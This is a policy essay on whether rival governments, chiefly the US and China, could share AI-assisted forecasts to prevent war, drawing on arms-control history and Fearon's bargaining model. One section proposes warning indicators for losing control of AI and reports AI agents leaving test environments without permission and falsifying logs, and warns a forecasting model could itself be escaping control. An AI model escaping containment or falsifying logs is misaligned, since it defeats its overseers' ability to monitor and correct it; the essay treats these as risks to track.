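Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. Alexander also thinks it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. But Mantic has already worked for the British government, and governments may listen more readily when they fear falling behind, though the same fear could make them less willing to share. Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared because Russia or China might have better systems.

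At the Harvard conference, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said she wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision" and a human to be responsible from there. That limit is sensible for joint forecasts, because a forecast that automatically raised or lowered military readiness would be an obvious target for data planted by a rival.

### Warning signs of losing control over AI

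Loss of control over AI would be especially hard to forecast, because no such catastrophe has happened and forecasters have a poor record on AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Some experts regard these errors as a single run of bad luck, because advances in AI tend to happen together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical averages fails in a field that changes so fast.

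An alternative is to watch for agreed warning signs. Intelligence analysts list in advance the steps that would probably come before an attack, and then look for them. The Institute for Security and Technology has adapted this method, known as indications and warning, to AI. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren presented it at conferences in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, and report in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they found a basis for structured dialogue. The three Americans were not representing their government.

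A shared list of indicators might include how often AI agents leave their test environments without permission, how often they falsify logs, and how much AI research companies let their systems do without human review. Events of the first two kinds happened in 2026, so a joint system could forecast them and score the forecasts within months. For example, each government could estimate the chance that one of its own companies will report an agent escaping its test environment in the next 90 days. The scores would depend on complete reporting, since a company that hides its incidents makes low forecasts look accurate.

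Broader measures of AI progress can also conflict. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, notes that Anthropic's own tests showed its latest models exceeding the earlier trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI found no speedup as of August 2026. Both governments would have to agree beforehand on whose measurements to use.

After more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called in July for the means to slow automated AI research, the Institute for Progress proposed a system of thresholds. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated research carried severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift effort to safety work or to spreading existing technology. The institute also recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. But its report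 also urges tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, so Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether a warning threshold was also meant to keep them behind.

Another advantage of counts of escapes and false logs over a language model's probability is that people and simple software can check them without the model. This matters because if AI systems were escaping human control, the forecasting model might be one of them.

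### A joint US–China laboratory

The most ambitious proposal, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), goes beyond warning and calls for the two countries to build the world's best AI systems together. Goldstein and Salib argue that a race for military AI is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because a country that is falling behind may attack while it still can. They think disarmament would sacrifice too much, since the same models that help armies could also cure diseases and create wealth. But models are software, which the leader can copy for its rival at almost no cost, so neither side has to fall behind.

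If the two governments simply promised to share their models, neither could trust the other not to keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory so good that nobody could do better alone. It would merge leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and receive both governments' AI investment. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally, and each would get a version adapted to its own values.

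The plan would still depend on trust. The laboratory would reassure both sides only as long as it stayed ahead, and either government could keep some of its best researchers and chips outside. Checking for this would require inspecting data centers, which could expose the secrets each side most wants to protect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls the risk of espionage and theft from including an adversary unacceptable. It instead proposes a partnership of the United States and its allies that would share information with rivals and might admit their inspectors. A full merger looks out of reach, given that Washington was tightening chip restrictions as recently as November 2026.

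A common forecasting model would be a much smaller step. It would have to be good enough for both governments to consult and open enough for both to test, but it would still serve its purpose if one side secretly had a better model. The two governments would have to give up separate national versions, because the main advantage of a common model is that either side can rerun it and get the same answer.

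## What the cases have in common, and whether joint forecasting would favor prevention

Joint forecasting by rivals is still a proposal, so the best evidence on how well it would work comes from arrangements that rivals have already tried.

| Arrangement | What rivals shared | Who judged it | Who ran it | Did it open? | When relations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian risk reduction centers, since 1988 | Notices in a set format | Each government for itself | Each government, at its own end | Yes | Treaty notices stopped in 2023; launch notices and line tests went on |
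| Warning room in Colorado, 1999–2000 | American launch data | Officers of both countries | United States | Yes, for about four weeks | Russia pulled out over Kosovo beforehand, then returned |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, Moscow | Reports of detected launches | Officers of both countries | Both governments | No | Talks lapsed |
| Sinai warning stations, 1976–1980 | Reports of military movements | American technicians | United States | Yes | Untested, because Egypt and Israel were making peace |
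| Nuclear-test monitoring from Vienna | Seismic and other readings | Each government for itself | International organization | Yes | Data kept flowing during the US–China dispute over a 2020 tremor |
| Studies of Iran and nuclear terrorism, 2009 and 2011 | A written judgment | Private experts from both countries | Research institutes | Yes | Russia skipped the last nuclear security summit |
| NATO–Russia missile threat assessment, 2010 | A written judgment | Officials of both sides | Both sides | In part: it named no country | Follow-up talks stalled |
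| Scientific reports on nuclear winter and AI | Published research | The authors | Scientific bodies, the UN and a British-hosted secretariat | Yes | The US declined to back the 2026 AI reports, which came out anyway |
| US–China AI incident channel | Notices of AI incidents | Undecided | Undecided | Not by late November 2026 | Untested |

### Why some lasted

Modest demands partly explain which arrangements lasted. The risk reduction centers did not require either side to share its sensors, and the earthquake readings sent to Vienna reveal little about anyone's forces. But the Moscow center failed even though it was inexpensive and its reports gave little detail. Egypt and Israel accepted far more intrusion, and their system ran until a peace treaty replaced it. The information a rival could exploit seems to matter more than cost or effort, which is why Russia did not show its own data on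 the screens in Colorado.

A treaty that both sides want gives a center message traffic, staff and a routine. Yearly figures that Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained from the American center show that its traffic closely follows treaties. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory, the center exchanged 578 messages in 2020 and none in the next two years, after the United States had left. Under a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, it exchanged seven messages in each direction every year from 2017 to 2022, although neither country had tested since the early 1990s.

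An angry government can also suspend a treaty. Russia suspended New START, while the separate 1988 launch agreement survived. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* names three other treaties that states had abandoned before then. Yet the Vienna network still operates, even though the treaty it supports is not in force and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Treaties therefore explain how much rivals share better than they explain whether the sharing survives.

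Some arrangements dealt with accidents or third parties, which made them less awkward for both sides. That helps explain what they could achieve, but not which ones lasted. The Moscow center was meant to prevent an accidental war, and it never opened. In the Sinai and in Vienna, the rivals suspect each other, yet both systems worked because much of the evidence comes from someone other than the suspected state.

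The American center's cyber messages suggest that rivals may share less when the danger is deliberate. The center handled only 26 of them from 2017 to 2022, compared with 12,892 under New START. Governments rarely announce their own hacking, but the low number may also reflect vague rules about when a notice is due. In 2020 Washington used the European part of the cyber system, which was built for reassurance, to report on SolarWinds, a hacking campaign that it blamed on Russia.

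The clearest difference between the Moscow center and the arrangements that survived is who had to act. The risk reduction centers and the Vienna network already had staff at work when relations soured, so a government had to deliberately withdraw to end its part. The Moscow center had not opened, and it could open only if both governments kept working on it, which neither did. The AI channel is still at that stage, where it can lapse if either government stops working on it.

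The political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, helps explain why adversaries agree to restrain their arms. In her account, states that had relied on informal understandings respond to the resulting uncertainty with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive checks. The timing of some cases fits. Gorbachev had been in power for eight months when he and Reagan agreed to study the risk reduction centers, and Putin signed the agreement on the Moscow center four weeks after his inauguration. Even if a change of leader explains why states signed an agreement, it doesn't explain whether they carried it out.

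These comparisons all have a selection problem because failed proposals leave few records. Much of what outsiders know about the Moscow center's legal talks, and about the collapse of the first NATO–Russia threat assessment in 2004, comes from leaked American cables. Suppose rivals make ten modest proposals and ten ambitious ones, and three of each succeed. If historians learn of every success but only one modest failure and five ambitious ones, modest proposals will appear to succeed three times in four and ambitious ones three times in eight. The table can show that an explanation fails in a particular case, but not how often modest arrangements work. The United States or its experts also took part in every case, so the record offers little evidence about rivals such as India and Pakistan.

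### Secrets and promises

Whether shared forecasts could prevent a war depends on why wars start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement both would prefer. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both think the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each ($50 minus $20), and any split that gives each more than $30 is better. If each is certain it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no split can give both that much.

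The same arithmetic shows how much disagreement peace can survive. If p is one state's estimate of its own chance of winning and r is the other's estimate of its own, a settlement exists when

(100p − 20) + (100r − 20) ≤ 100, or p + r ≤ 1.4

Each could therefore give itself a 70 percent chance, which cannot be right for both, and they would still have a deal to find.

In principle, rival states could share what they know, agree on one estimate and find a deal that both prefer to war. Fearon argues that they often don't because each has reasons to misstate its private information. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it so that the rival cannot prepare. If a state can make a statement without risk or sacrifice, the rival should ignore it, because a bluffing state would say the same thing. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that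 Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect because officials in Berlin already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilizing an army is more convincing than a warning, but it can cause the war it is meant to prevent.

As an exception, Fearon allows in a footnote that statements made with little effort or risk can carry information if similar situations recur often enough for a state to build a reputation. This is the best theoretical support for scoring joint forecasts regularly, but, as noted, a track record offers little protection against a single lie.

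His other main cause of war is that neither side can trust the other's promise to keep the peace. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a shootout, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. They cannot rely on a truce even though they know everything about each other. With the costs in the $100 example, no settlement is safe if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points. A nuclear war would cost far more, so a settlement could be safe even with a larger first-strike advantage.

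Promises also fail when power is shifting. A declining state may attack because it fears the terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise to leave Austria alone in the Balkans later. In Fearon's model, this kind of war happens even though both states agree about their relative power. Sharing information does not help and could do harm, because if both governments accepted a forecast that one would pull ahead in five years, the other would know how long it had to act.

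The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war, secrets and untrustworthy promises, to a race for AI far more capable than people. It finds a significant risk of war before one state builds such AI, and treats untrustworthy promises as a larger cause than secrets. If that is right, a joint forecast would not address the larger cause of such a war.

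Shared warning has the most to offer in false alarms, which fall outside both causes. In a false alarm, neither state wants to attack unless the other is attacking, and Fearon thinks two states could easily sort this out by talking. That works in principle, but the message has to arrive in time, which Norway's letter did not in 1995, and the receiver has to believe it.

### What openness gives away

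A promise is easier to trust when the rival can check it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse to be checked. In their model one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Let τ be the chance that the watcher detects the arming in a given period. If τ is too low, cheating pays. Admitting inspectors raises τ, but the inspectors also see things that would help their government win a war. Past a certain point the watcher would gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs

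τ(min) ≤ τ ≤ τ(max)

where the lower limit is enough openness to deter cheating and the upper limit is the most that is safe for the state under inspection. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no amount of inspection will work. If inspection revealed nothing except arming, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

The problem was at its worst in Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors had to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programs and guarded him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. When Iraq obstructed inspections of such sites, Washington took this as proof that it was hiding weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

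The 2003 war might have happened even without the trade-off, contrary to Coe and Vaynman's conclusion, because on their own account the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and proof of disarmament might not have satisfied it. They have better evidence for the trade-off itself. In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which nobody abroad knew. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them.

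Negotiators can sometimes limit the secrets that monitoring exposes. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anytime and anywhere, but then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a factory-gate sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

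Applied to warning, the model helps explain the table. A launch notice requires a state to reveal little else, because the other side can check it by radar. A live feed meant to calm a government during a possible attack must reveal enough that an attacker could not fake it, which is more than Moscow or Washington would show. A forecast built on secret data has the same weakness. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor as one solution, but add that a rival may infiltrate it, as happened in Iraq. An outside company running a joint forecast on two governments' secrets would be an obvious target for both.

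### The case for prevention

A forecast of how a rival will react can help a government avoid a clash or choose the moment to attack, so no forecasting system can serve only peaceful purposes. A system favors prevention if it helps people trying to avoid a catastrophe more than people hoping to profit from one. Both governments will have private forecasting tools anyway, so a joint system should be compared with a world in which they have only those tools.

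The first benefit would be fewer mistaken reactions to false alarms. A forecast cannot establish within ten minutes whether a missile alarm is real, but it can give officers a starting probability for judging it. In the invented example of a single alarm, if the starting chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the chance that the alarm is real is about 49 percent. If a good joint forecast had shown that the true starting chance was 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 9 percent. However, a government planning an attack would push the joint forecast down, so officers should trust a low figure only where they can check the reasons for it, as Moscow could check the American message of September 2001.

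Joint forecasts could also show both governments what they would lose in a war. In Fearon's model, greater losses for either side widen the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. Nuclear winter research gave Reagan and Gorbachev a similar warning, though its effect was probably modest.

A forecast that war would ruin both states discourages both from fighting, but a forecast that one would suffer far more gives its rival leverage. In the $100 example with even odds, the most one state could demand before the other preferred to fight is $70. If a forecast showed that war would cost the other state $40 instead of $20, the demand could rise to $90.

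Another argument for exchanging forecasts is that it would keep officials in contact. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that routine messaging made it easier for the American and Russian centers to stay open after 2022. They concede that the centers could not handle Russia's deliberate nuclear threats and were not designed to. Contact alone may not achieve much, since the goodwill in the Colorado room did not get the Moscow center built. But scoring forecasts on an agreed list of questions each month would at least give technical staff a reason to meet when ministers had stopped talking.

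Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue that AI is advancing so fast that even a small speed-up could bring a protective tool into use before the danger it guards against. One actor can do this alone by collecting training data, building good tests or assigning computing power to the task, whereas delaying a dangerous tool usually takes wide agreement. They expect such efforts to bring forward the most obviously profitable tools by only weeks or months, but neglected ones perhaps by years. Commercial forecasting is already profitable, so public money would do little to speed it up. Support could matter more for a system that two rival governments could both test, because it has no obvious buyer.

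The history of test monitoring supports their point about preparation, because the Vienna network built on two decades of practice exchanges. It also shows that protective research can help with evasion, since the theory of how to muffle a test came out of work on detection. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools can do harm, for example by helping small groups hold on to power or making threats more credible.

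### The case that it would help an attacker

A government might join a common system while keeping a better one for itself. Before the war of 1904, Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in northeast Asia than Russia had about Japan's. Japan could not reveal how it planned to win without reducing its chance of winning. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. If "almost certainly" means 95 percent, the two estimates add up to 1.45, just past the limit in the $100 example.

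A shared model using public information would probably not have helped, because most European observers also expected Russia to beat Japan. It might have made the Tsar's advisers more confident. However, Japan's advantage did not depend on a joint system, and a modern rival's would not either. The weaker side could come to rely on the joint forecast and neglect its own intelligence, so each government would need to keep its own analysts and treat the forecast as one source among several.

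Governments may also use the system selectively. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states have pursued arms control for advantage as well as for stability and disarmament, often all at once, and finds all three motives in the American negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defense. A government seeking advantage could promote questions about its rival's dangerous patrols and block questions about its own. American and Soviet seismologists chose their readings in much the same way in 1959. The remedy is to fix the questions and dates in advance and let both sides see the public data behind each figure, as governments can with the recordings from Vienna.

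The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute skeptical of arms control, doubts that such remedies last. It argues that hostile states will not limit what they need for their goals, and that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. A forecasting partnership would face a similar risk, because its supporters would be tempted to explain away a rival's false figures. But an exchange of forecasts does not limit weapons, so a rival would gain less by cheating on it than by cheating on an arms treaty. The United States also openly accused China in 2026 of a secret nuclear test, although Washington had no joint project with Beijing to protect.

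The most serious objection is that a government could use a joint system to hide preparations for war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference on the Serbian crisis while secretly backing Austria's plans. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down. A government could deceive a rival through a joint forecast in the same way, by keeping its risk estimates low and having its experts cooperate until the last week before war.

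Defenders of joint forecasting can answer that an attacker can already use diplomacy to give false reassurance, and that officials could adopt a rule that a joint forecast may raise their guard but never lower it. The rule works, but it prevents the forecast from correcting false alarms, which is the first benefit claimed for the system. A government that lets the forecast lower its guard accepts some risk of deception. A compromise is to accept reassurance only on points the government can check, and to ignore a rival's low estimate of its own likelihood of attacking.

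### Which questions to ask

Whether joint forecasting favors prevention or attack depends less on the model's accuracy than on the questions the two governments ask it.

| Question | Use in preventing harm | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI agent escape a company's test in the next 90 days? | Prompts repairs and prepares the incident channel | Slight: shows which companies are careless |
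| Will ships of the two navies collide this month? | Persuades captains to keep their distance | Some: may reveal patrol plans |
| How many people would go hungry after a nuclear war? | Shows both sides what they would lose | Some, if one side would lose far more |
| How would the rival's leaders react to the seizure of an island? | Might deter the seizure if the forecast is grim | Large: helps choose the time and place |
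| Which country will lead in military AI in 2030? | Little | Large: tells the trailing side how long it has |

Joint forecasting works best for questions about accidents, because both governments want the answer, they can score the forecasts within months, and much of the evidence is public or open to checking. Fearon offers unexpected support for this limited use. He suspects that honest mistakes about a complicated world may cause more disagreement over relative power than secrets do, and he knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because a rival stood firm. A common model built on public data would address errors of reasoning without requiring either government to give up secrets, although the 1904 case shows that a shared public view can be wrong.

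A joint forecasting system would probably favor prevention if it covered only accidents, third parties and shared losses, because it would give an attacker little information that its own tools could not. If it also covered the two states' reactions and relative power, it would probably favor attack. Both governments should agree on the limits before the system becomes known for accuracy, because officials who had seen it predict ship collisions well would be eager to use it to predict who would win a war.
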